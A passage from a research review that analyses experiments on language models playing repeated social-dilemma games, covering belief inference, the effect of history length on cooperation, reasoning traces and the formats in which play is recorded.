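The models in these tests answered without writing out any reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a model that does reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each with 30 rounds, against five strategies (50 games each): always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and coin-flipping. The prompt showed the ten most recent rounds. The model's moves affected the evidence it saw later, unlike in the experiments with random histories.

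The experimenters asked about the opponent's type, as described in the first section, and about the model's next move. They asked both questions with an empty reasoning trace and again after each sentence, which gives one curve for the model's belief and another for its intended action.

Here are the results before and after reasoning:

| Opponent | Right type, before | Right type, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
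|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Coin-flipper | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

(The columns for the best move give the average probability that the model assigned to it.)

Reasoning seems to improve play against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but much of the improvement can come from a general shift towards defection, without any better understanding of the opponent. Defection is the best move against the first three opponents in the table, and also against grim trigger once the model has set it off. Before reasoning, the model was more likely to cooperate than defect against every opponent, with a probability of cooperating between 66% and 73% for the four other than grim trigger. After reasoning, it was more likely to defect against all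 of them, including tit-for-tat. The gap between play and understanding is clearest with the coin-flipper, which the model recognised in only 26% of rounds even though it gave the best move a probability of 87%.

In about half of the tit-for-tat rounds, the model settled on the wrong opponent type. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had given the right answer earlier in the trace. The collapse in round 10 described in the first section is one example. In round 17 of another game, the model considered tit-for-tat, soon turned to the idea that the opponent was trying to punish or exploit the player, and then defected.

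The 94.6% is weaker evidence of abandonment than it seems, because a long trace gives the model many chances to name the right answer. A model that picked one of the five types at random after each sentence would name the right one at least once within 13 sentences 94.5% of the time. Successive answers in a real trace are not independent, but the traces are also much longer (the one in round 10 ran to more than 75 sentences). Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't report how often rounds that ended with the right answer had passed through a wrong one, which would be a useful comparison. Accuracy was 49% before reasoning and 51% after it, which suggests that the model switched to the right answer about as often as it switched away from it. Individual traces, such as the one in round 10, are better evidence of abandonment.

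The model may have wavered partly because it kept rereading the history, which gave it more chances to misinterpret old moves. Against always cooperate and always defect, it used about 31% of its sentences to identify the opponent. Against the more ambiguous opponents it used about half that share, and by the middle of the game 46% of its sentences went over the history again or backtracked.

The model also expressed less confusion in later rounds, whether or not its belief was right. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability it assigned to the true type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.48 in the next ten and 0.43 in the last ten. These averages combine games in which the model settled on the right opponent with games in which it settled on a wrong one. Over the same periods, the model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

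The model's own play helps sustain this mistake. When it defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round. The record fills with mutual defection, as it would against an opponent that always defects, and this leads the model to defect again.

### How much the ten-round window hides

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. Once the model has set off grim trigger and the opponent's last cooperation has dropped out of the window, nothing the model does can distinguish grim trigger from always defect. Before the model first defects, it can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat or always cooperate, because all three cooperate with a cooperative player. The low accuracy against grim trigger is therefore weak evidence of bad inference.

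Tit-for-tat can also look like always defect, but here the model can tell them apart by cooperating once. Tit-for-tat will cooperate in the following round, and always defect will not.

This test risks few points. With a 70% chance of another round, defecting forever against an opponent who also defects earns an average of 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3 points. Cooperating once and then defecting while waiting for the reply loses 1 point if the opponent keeps defecting. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the model gets 0 points in the first round and 5 in the second. It can then cooperate again, get 0 points while tit-for-tat retaliates, and get 3 points in every round after that. Its expected total is 0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.343 × 10 = 6.9 points, or 3.6 more than from continued defection. The test therefore raises the model's expected score if the probability that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat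 is above 1/4.6, or about 22%.

After ten mutual defections, when the model can no longer see the first round, the correct probability that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat is about one third. The model can't know whether it is, but it should still try cooperating. If it keeps defecting, the limited window only partly explains why.

The window can't explain the results for the coin-flipper. Given the model's own moves, at most 5 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves fit any of the other four strategies, so a full window is enough to identify the coin-flipper more than 99% of the time. Yet in rounds 21 to 30, the model gave the coin-flipper an average probability of only 0.39.

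Because all five strategies are known, one could calculate the correct belief for every window in the experiment and subtract it from the model's. Tirapongprasert and colleagues don't do this, so their figures for tit-for-tat combine errors caused by missing information with errors caused by bad inference.

### From belief to action

A correct belief helps only if the model acts on it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action would have the highest expected payoff if the belief their probe decoded were true, then compared it with the model's own choice. The calculated action had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of 1,000 games.

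With two actions, the 95% figure mainly shows how often the decoded belief pointed to the better action. It doesn't mean that the models chose badly in 95% of games, because the comparison used the probability that a model gave to each action. If a model gave the better action a probability of 99%, always choosing that action would still earn slightly more, so the game would count towards the 95%.

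Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. If the stakes were equal in every game, a player would achieve the same by picking the better action about two thirds of the time. Acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used each model's most likely action instead of its probabilities.

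Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but gave it lower and widely varying probabilities when it was called B. The bias toward A remained when the experimenters listed B first. In a prisoner's dilemma where A stands for cooperation, this bias would look like a tendency to cooperate.

It is less clear whether the models use the decoded belief. A probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information, but the model may be choosing its action on some other basis. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues changed the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices towards the ones it makes against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. So the decoded belief influences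 the model's choices, but not strongly.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found even less influence in a similar test of gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. They could predict from the model's internal activity how decided it was, but pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a push in a random direction. Editing the text of its reasoning worked far better. When the model was still less than 70% sure of the move it would eventually make, adding one sentence in favour of its second choice always changed its preference to that move. A maze isn't a repeated game, and other edits might have worked, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the information a probe can decode drives the model's choice.

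The readout used by Tirapongprasert and colleagues has a different weakness. It shows what the model would answer if someone stopped it and asked about the opponent, and the question itself may prompt an inference the model would not otherwise have made. Against all five opponents, they found that changes in the belief predict later changes in the intended action better than the reverse. This is consistent with the belief guiding the action, but both could be responding to the same part of the history.

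Models can also play better without making better predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play 150 rounds as an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, against a programmed employer choosing whether to inspect. Some models had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised the payoffs of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash, much as it had helped GPT-4 in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance. Groups that changed their move more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

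### Do the failures carry over to stronger models?

The models in the two main studies have between 14 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their tests on GPT-5.4 mini, which answered directly, and on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering. The researchers had to rely on stated beliefs for these models because they had no access to their internal activity.

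The two reasoning models identified opponents much more accurately than the open-weight models did. Their belief updates also became less coherent over the game, but more slowly than the open-weight models' did. GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no gap between belief and action in games with two actions, where following its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, that share rose to 28.1%.

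Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give a reason to expect that models which can reason will update better. They asked models to identify one of eight fictional proteins from up to six measurements, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, even open models from 2026 gave badly wrong probabilities, although the newer ones often named the likeliest protein. With reasoning, their answers were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were mostly slips in the arithmetic. This task closely resembles the one with two known types of opponent, so much of the drift in Sobotka and colleagues' open-weight models may come from making them answer at once. Six measurements are far fewer than thirty rounds, however. In a guessing game that ran longer, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for about ten answers. (What reasoning does to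 cooperation when the history is long is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

Strong models can also adapt to opponents that adapt to them. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against three programs, in blocks of 40 rounds. The programs ranged from one that did not reason about the other player's beliefs to one that anticipated how its opponent would anticipate it. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each program and did better than the 184 people who played the same game.

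GPT-5.4 had more trouble when Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, asked it to report an opponent's hidden state. They used a hide-and-seek game in which the seeker wins if both players make the same choice and the hider wins if they make different ones. The programmed opponents kept updating an estimate of what the model would do, and GPT-5.4 had to infer that estimate from the history. Its answers had a larger average squared error than answering 50% every time would have had. Always answering 50% would have been fairly accurate, however, because the true estimates rarely strayed far from 50%.

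Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the correct estimate. It chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36 when it used its own estimate. So it could act on a correct belief but often failed to form one. The open-weight models that Sobotka and colleagues tested mostly formed good enough beliefs but were worse at acting on them.

The difference may come from the games as much as from the models. Against an opponent that ignores the past, a model needs little more than a count of the opponent's moves, so it has few chances to make a mistake before choosing its own move. Against an opponent that learns, the model has to track what the opponent has learned so far. Tit-for-tat is between the two because its rule is simple but its moves depend on the model's own. None of these studies repeated the sentence-by-sentence test against tit-for-tat with a stronger model, so it is unknown how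 often a stronger model would mistake tit-for-tat's retaliation for constant defection.

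## How much history the model sees

Showing a model more of the game's history can raise or lower its cooperation rate, and an early result was the opposite of most later ones.

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play 100-round games against an opponent that always defected. Defecting is the best reply to such an opponent, and Llama 2 settled on it within about five to ten rounds. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting until the end. When the prompt showed the full history, it soon started to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated almost all the time, which earned it 0 points per round instead of 1. Fontana and colleagues therefore used a ten-round window for the rest of their experiments. The window made no difference to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 took much longer to settle on defection.

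The longer record gave Llama 2 no good reason to cooperate. Ninety defections by the opponent support the same conclusion as ten, and the full history added little else beyond the model's own early cooperation. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was bad at extracting useful information from long prompts and generally preferred positive concepts such as cooperation. They did not test this explanation separately, but prompt length is a plausible cause because the content hardly changed.

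When both players are language models, a longer history window usually includes more old defections, and cooperation then tends to fall.

### Seven models with windows from 0 to 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, seeing a window of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Each round's moves and payoffs were shown on one line; other formats can give different results. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round, asked them to get the highest total in the long run, and had them reason in writing before each move. Each combination of model, game and window was run three times.

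In all four games, defecting is tempting in a single round but everyone does better if everyone cooperates:

| Game | All cooperate | All defect | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 each | 100 each | 300 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Public goods game (three players) | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 for the defector, 1 for each of the others |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | 6 for claiming 4 against a claim of 5, 2 for the other |
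| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | Up to 20 for the defector |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player with the lower claim gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

Without any history, the models mostly defected, which makes sense because nobody can reward or punish a move that nobody remembers. One or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. Longer windows lowered it again in many settings, as these cooperation rates (in percent) show:

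| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
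| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues call this decline the "memory curse". They classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed and the other 10 as immune. The split is sound if "cursed" only means that cooperation was lower with a window of 80 rounds than with a window of two. Cooperation fell by 3.0 to 85.4 points in the 18 cursed combinations and by at most 1.3 points in the others.

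Their descriptions of the two groups are less accurate. They describe the decay in all 18 cursed settings as severe, but one of these, Mistral-7B in the trust game, fell by only three points. They also say the immune settings kept cooperation at 95% or more for every window. Even excluding the window of zero, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in only 0.4% of rounds in the traveler's dilemma when it saw one round, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped to 90.2% in the trust game when it saw ten.

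Most of the falls were large, however, with 15 of the 18 exceeding 20 points and a median of about 39 points. The average cooperation rate across all 28 settings fell from 77% with two rounds of history to 50% with 80 rounds.

The choice of game matters as much as the choice of model. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round whenever they saw any history, so a study of that game alone would mostly have found that the amount of history had no effect.

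A model's cooperation rate can also fall much more sharply than its payoff. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rate in the traveler's dilemma fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points per round. The model had probably switched from claiming 5 to claiming 4 most of the time. GPT-OSS-20B lost much more in the prisoner's dilemma, where its average payoff fell from 189 to 114 points. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 200.

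With only three runs, some of the individual figures are unreliable. In the main results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 5.2% of rounds in the public goods game with a window of 80. A later table gives 21.2% for the same setting, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points.

### The same strategy with a longer record

A longer record can lower cooperation even if the model reads every move correctly and never changes its strategy, because a longer record is more likely to include a defection. Suppose a player cooperates unless its window contains a defection by the opponent, and the opponent ignores the history and defects by accident in 1% of rounds. The player then cooperates in 0.99² = 98% of rounds with a window of two rounds, 90% with a window of ten and 45% with a window of 80.

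The player follows the same rule throughout, and the difference between 98% and 45% arises only because a longer window gives it more defections to react to, not because memory has made it vindictive.

A longer record gives the player more moves to misread, which would also lower cooperation. A lower cooperation rate therefore can't show whether the player made a tracking error.

When both players retaliate, a single defection can start a long series of them. Each retaliation enters both players' records and gives them another reason to defect. Liu and colleagues think this is how cooperation broke down in their games. With a window of two, Gemma-3-12B responded to a defection in the trust game by switching to cooperation to try to break the pattern. With a window of 80, it kept defecting in round 256 on the grounds that the other player always defected. In round 500 of a public goods game,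 GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning was a copy of the record's line for the previous round, when everyone had defected.

As with tit-for-tat in the previous section, cooperating once can reveal whether the opponent would cooperate again, which is especially worthwhile when there is a 99% chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues used, a player who cooperates once loses 100 points if the opponent defects. If the move restores mutual cooperation, the player gains 100 points in each later round, and there are 99 of those on average. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 1%. A lower estimate of that chance may be reasonable if the model's history includes many failed attempts, but a long run of mutual defection without any attempts is weak evidence that they would fail.

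### Replacing old rounds with invented ones

Liu and colleagues tried to separate the content of the record from its length. They kept the window at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the oldest rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. Only the most recent rounds came from the actual game. The table shows the resulting cooperation rates, next to those for ordinary windows of two and 80 rounds:

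| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% | 29% |

Every model cooperated more when its prompt contained 78 invented rounds and two real ones than when it contained 80 real rounds or only two real rounds. So a long record does not lower cooperation by itself, and a record of friendly play can raise it.

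Most of the gain disappeared when half of the record was real. Mistral-7B cooperated slightly less with the mixed record than with the fully real one. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B is very uncertain because its standard deviation across the three runs was 35 points.

Both players saw invented rounds, so part of the gain comes from each facing a more cooperative partner. Their cooperative moves then entered the real part of the record and encouraged further cooperation.

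Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of the record causes the decline. This is the simplest explanation, but their experiment only rules out prompt length as the sole cause. A model may also read 78 identical lines more accurately than a mixture of cooperation and defection, just as GPT-4o-mini got totals right when every round had been the same. They did not ask the models what had happened in earlier rounds, so they can't tell how many moves the models misread in either condition.

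A second version used the traveler's dilemma and mixed invented rounds of mutual defection with rounds of mutual cooperation. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 3% with the mixed record and 42% with the purely cooperative one. Mistral-7B's rates were 29% and 52%. These differences would be expected if the models react to the defections, but the mixed record is again harder to read.

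Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round with either record, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of immunity. But they chose the proportions of the mixture to match the original play, and Llama-3.3-70B had almost always claimed 5 in this game. If they based the proportions on its own games, its mixture contained hardly any defections.

The same problem affects most of the settings that Liu and colleagues call immune. If both players cooperate from the start, even an 80-round record contains nothing to retaliate against. Some of the strongest cooperators mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning traces, and Liu and colleagues argue that these models noticed unfavorable evidence and cooperated despite it. Where the record contained no defections, those mentions must have been about hypothetical ones. Testing whether the models can forgive would require a record in which the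 opponent defected.

### Pairing short and long memories

Liu and colleagues tested whether long records make a model less cooperative by pairing two copies of the same model in the trust game, one that saw two rounds of history and one that saw 80. For all five models they tried, the copy with the long window cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points, even though both copies had played the same rounds. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 32% of rounds with the short window and in 4% with the long one.

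The two copies of Llama-4-Scout are the same model playing the same game, but their logged play differs enough to suggest quite different dispositions. Some of the gap may come from the role rather than the window, because the copy with the long window was always player 2 and the published rules give the two roles different payoffs. Swapping the roles would have settled this.

Results varied more in the three-player public goods game. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B with a short window played two with long windows, it cooperated in 38% of rounds, compared with 5% for the other two. For Llama-4-Scout, the gap was less than one percentage point.

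Liu and colleagues also argue that a single player with a long memory spreads distrust through the group. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups cooperated in 47% of rounds when all three players had short memories and in 28% when one had a long memory. Llama-4-Scout's groups instead cooperated more with one long-memory player (89%) than with none (83%). Their rate was 90% with two such players and fell to 46% with three.

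### Taking away the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with an instruction to output only the move. Cooperation was lower with a window of 80 rounds than with a window of two in 12 of the 28 settings, compared with 18 when the models reasoned in writing. Averaged over all settings, it fell from 75% to 60%, roughly half the drop from 77% to 50% with written reasoning.

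Liu and colleagues emphasise larger effects by picking, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. For Llama-3.3-70B this is the trust game, where its cooperation rate with a window of 80 was 100% without reasoning and 7% with it. They argue that averages hide the effect because several models cooperate all the time in the easier games. That is a fair point, but choosing the worst game for each model exaggerates the typical effect. In some settings, reasoning increased cooperation. With the same window, Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public goods game without reasoning, but it contributed in 53% of rounds with it.

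Reasoning made the smallest difference to the two GPT-OSS models. OpenAI trained both to reason before they answer, so an instruction to output only the move may not have stopped them from reasoning.

The results without reasoning also probably contain a mistake. Several models played much as they did with reasoning, but only at a window of three rounds. Gemma-3-12B, for example, contributed in 79% of public goods rounds at that window and in none at any other, while its rate with reasoning was 71%. Perhaps the program used the wrong prompt for these runs. The comparison between windows of two and 80 rounds doesn't depend on them.

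Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lowers cooperation because the models use it to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. It could also lower cooperation by helping a model correctly infer that its opponent is unlikely to cooperate, or by giving the model more chances to misread the record. Telling these explanations apart requires checking the reasoning against the actual history.

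### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues counted words in about 378,000 reasoning traces. With longer windows, the models used fewer cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", but their use of words about danger or betrayal stayed about the same. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the frequency of cooperative words fell by 57%. Words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", were more common in the immune settings than in the cursed ones.

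These counts can't show which came first. A model may write less about mutual benefit because it has already chosen to defect, whatever led to that choice.

To test the direction of cause and effect, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 traces from the public goods game that discussed the long-term consequences of a move. They selected the traces by their reasoning style and not by the move at the end. They left the original weights of the model unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. With a window of 80, cooperation rose in all four games:

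| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The other three games were not in the training data, and the cooperative move had a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model did not just learn to repeat one label. But in about 98% of the traces that passed such a filter, the player then cooperated. Mistral-7B may therefore have learned to cooperate in general, whether or not it thinks about the future. Training another copy on cooperative traces that don't discuss the future would have been a useful control.

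The trained model also cooperated nearly all the time in three of the games when it saw only two rounds. Two copies playing each other rarely defect, so even a long history contains mostly cooperation. Pairing the trained model with an opponent that always defects would be more informative. A model that weighs long-term consequences should eventually stop cooperating with this opponent, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

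### Crowds of agents and human players

Showing a model even one to three past rounds can reduce cooperation. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, in a simulated two-dimensional space. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate, then played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. In the main experiment, each agent also had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Its memory held its most recent encounters with each neighbour.

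| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The agents of Hishiki and colleagues always saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting. Even an agent with "no memory" therefore had some information about its neighbours' last move, much like a player with a window of one. So the top row need not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose models mostly defected when they had no history.

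The rules of this simulation also make records look bad. Half of the agents started out as defectors, and the program flipped each agent's chosen move with a probability of 3%. Agents without memory had about 18 neighbours on average, which gives a 42% chance in any step that the program flipped at least one neighbour's move. Without memory, an accidental defection disappears from the prompt as soon as the neighbour cooperates again, but with memory it stays for one to three more encounters.

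An agent also had to play the same move against everyone nearby, so it couldn't retaliate against one neighbour without hurting the rest. This may help explain why such short memories had such a large effect. Hishiki and colleagues did not run the simulation without the random flips, which would have shown how much the flips contributed.

When agents remembered three encounters, removing the personality scores raised cooperation from 0.08 to 0.51. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with traits such as low agreeableness defect first, and that memory then spreads the distrust. The comparison is a little uneven because they ran ten trials with the scores and only three without.

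People also cooperate more with some memory than with none, but the benefit may not keep growing with more memory. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen partner from the group in each round. The screen showed the moves from none, one, two, three or four of the pair's most recent meetings. Partners were anonymous, so students couldn't use their own memory to fill in the rest.

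Without this information, cooperation fell to about 10%. In the second half of the experiment, it peaked at about 60% among students who saw two past meetings. Ma and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than with zero or four meetings, but they report no such difference from one or three, so the peak is not very sharp.

Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that too long a memory harms cooperation between people. But four meetings is not a long memory, and cooperation eventually exceeded 50% in all the groups that had any memory of past meetings. The experiment can't show what would happen with a memory of 80 meetings.

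Its most relevant finding may be that a longer memory made both cooperation and defection more stable. When the record showed only cooperation, students were less likely to defect if the record was longer. When it showed only defection, students who saw one meeting were more likely to try cooperating than those who saw two or more. The language models showed a similar pattern. Pairs that cooperated from the start usually kept cooperating whatever the length of the window, while pairs that had begun to defect had more trouble returning to cooperation when the window was long.

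### Cutting the history in the middle of a game

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model starts cooperating again once the opponent's old defections disappear from its prompt. GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash each played 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the program deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Half of the agents never saw any history.

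Monoli and colleagues found that cooperation fell after the intervention in every group. They conclude that the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation that deleting the evidence couldn't undo. These are the changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| Change after 14 rounds | All agents | Agents shown history | Agents shown no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | −5.4 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
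| Opponent's defections deleted | −5.1 | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Last three rounds kept | −4.4 | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −7.0 | −9.2 | −4.9 |

Cooperation fell about as much in the control group as in the others, so the deletions can't explain the overall decline. Among agents that saw the history, cooperation fell most in the control group and least among agents shown a record with the defections deleted. Taken at face value, this suggests that deleting defections slightly helped cooperation.

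Even the gap of about 6 points between the control group and the group with deleted defections is probably noise. Agents that never saw any history had none to delete, yet the changes in their cooperation rate still differed by more than 5 points between groups.

Much of the decline comes from the first round. All agents that saw the history cooperated in that round, before they had any evidence about the opponent, and Monoli and colleagues included it in the "before" average. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first round and then in 10% of later rounds. Its average is (1 + 13 × 0.1)/14 = 16.4% over the first 14 rounds and 10% over the last six, a fall of 6.4 points even though it plays the same way after the first round. The average fall among agents that saw the history was 7.6 points.

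Defection was also the best move against this opponent in every round. The preview version of Gemini 3 Flash never cooperated after round 14. Monoli and colleagues describe it as stuck in defection, but it was making the best move in each of those rounds.

Some agents wrote reflections on the game, which the program kept in later prompts. Their cooperation rate fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for agents that didn't write any. Monoli and colleagues argue that the reflections kept the agents from adapting to the changed record. But the gap was almost as large in the control group, where the record hadn't changed. The reflections may instead have helped the agents remember that the opponent always defected.

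These results don't contradict the experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced old rounds with false evidence of cooperation. The opponent in that experiment was another copy of the model, which could respond to a cooperative move. Monoli and colleagues only removed evidence, and their opponent defected whatever the model did. The last three or seven rounds still showed the opponent defecting every time, so a model that read them correctly had no more reason to cooperate than one that saw the entire game. An agent that wrote reflections could also still find its own account of the deleted defections in the prompt.

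## Full transcripts, tables and summaries

Two prompts can cover the same rounds and still present them in very different forms. Researchers use the word "memory" for at least four kinds of record. Suppose a game has lasted 40 rounds and the model wrote 150 words before each move. Before round 41, the program could show it any of these:

| Record | Length | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
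| Chat transcript with the model's own replies | Over 6,000 words | Every move in order, plus the model's reasons and plans | Nothing, but the moves lie far apart and old mistakes in reasoning stay in view |
| Table of moves | 40 lines | Every move in order | Reasons and plans |
| Statistics computed by a program | A few lines | Exact counts, totals and averages | The order of the moves |
| Summary written by the model | A few sentences | Whatever the model chose to write down, possibly including its plan | Everything else, and what remains may be wrong |

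Studies don't always use these words in the same way. In particular, some "summaries" leave out no moves at all.

### Eighteen drivers and eight kinds of record

Goodyear and colleagues compared several records of play in a traffic game. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, simultaneously chose a route in each of 40 rounds. In one version there were two routes, and each driver lost 210 points plus 10 for every driver on the chosen route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and each loses 300 points, since a driver who switched would lose 310.

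The other version added a free shortcut between the two routes. A driver who took it avoided the fixed charge of 210 points and instead used two stretches of road that each cost 10 points for every driver on it. With 18 drivers, each stretch costs at most 180, so the shortcut is the cheapest choice whatever the others do. But if all 18 take it, everyone pays 360, which is 60 more than without the shortcut. This is Braess's paradox, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

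Goodyear and colleagues built eight kinds of record by combining three two-way choices. The record was either a chat transcript or what they call a summary, which was really a table of moves, since it listed every round and left out only the model's earlier replies. Each record showed either the driver's payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it could have earned in each round by choosing differently. Each also showed either everyone's moves or only the driver's own.

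This is how many of the 18 drivers took the shortcut on average (in equilibrium, all of them do):

| Information about each round | Chat transcript | Table of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's moves | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own moves | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's moves | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own moves | 17.5 | 17.7 |

If drivers picked one of the three routes at random, 6 would take the shortcut on average, so GPT-4o did worse than chance when it was given the chat transcript (top row). People who played the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.8.

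Averaged over the other choices, using a table raised the number by 5.4 drivers, showing regrets raised it by 5.7, and hiding the others' moves raised it by 4.1. These effects aren't additive: when GPT-4o saw regrets and only its own moves, it did almost equally well with either kind of record.

The shortcut is an unusual test of memory, because a driver that works out the costs needs no history, and extra information can only distract it. Regrets also nearly reveal the answer, since they are always zero on the shortcut and at least 30 on the other routes.

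The version with two routes is more demanding. With every type of record, each route averaged about nine drivers, as it would in equilibrium. But with chat transcripts, the drivers mostly moved together, and only about 15% of them were on the emptier route in a typical round. With tables, this share rose to about 40%, close to the ideal of 50%, and regret was four to five times lower.

The tables stopped GPT-4o from herding, but they didn't lead it to a more even split than chance would. If all 18 drivers flipped a coin in every round, an average of 7.3 of them, or 41%, would take the emptier route.

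Goodyear and colleagues measured how stable the model's play was by counting how often each driver changed routes, which can happen up to 39 times in 40 rounds. Drivers changed routes less often with tables than with chat transcripts, and less often when they saw only their own moves. With a table of their own moves and regrets, they changed far less often than two standard learning algorithms that had similar regret in this version of the game. Fewer changes aren't always a sign of better play, because flipping a coin every round is also an equilibrium here and produces an average of 19.5 changes per driver.

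In the version with two routes, a driver can work out how many drivers took each route even when the prompt hides the others' moves. Its payoff is 190 minus 10 for each driver on its route, so a driver who earned 60 can tell that 13 drivers took its route and 5 took the other. If the driver plays differently when the prompt states these numbers, the cause is how the record presents them, because the driver could already have worked them out.

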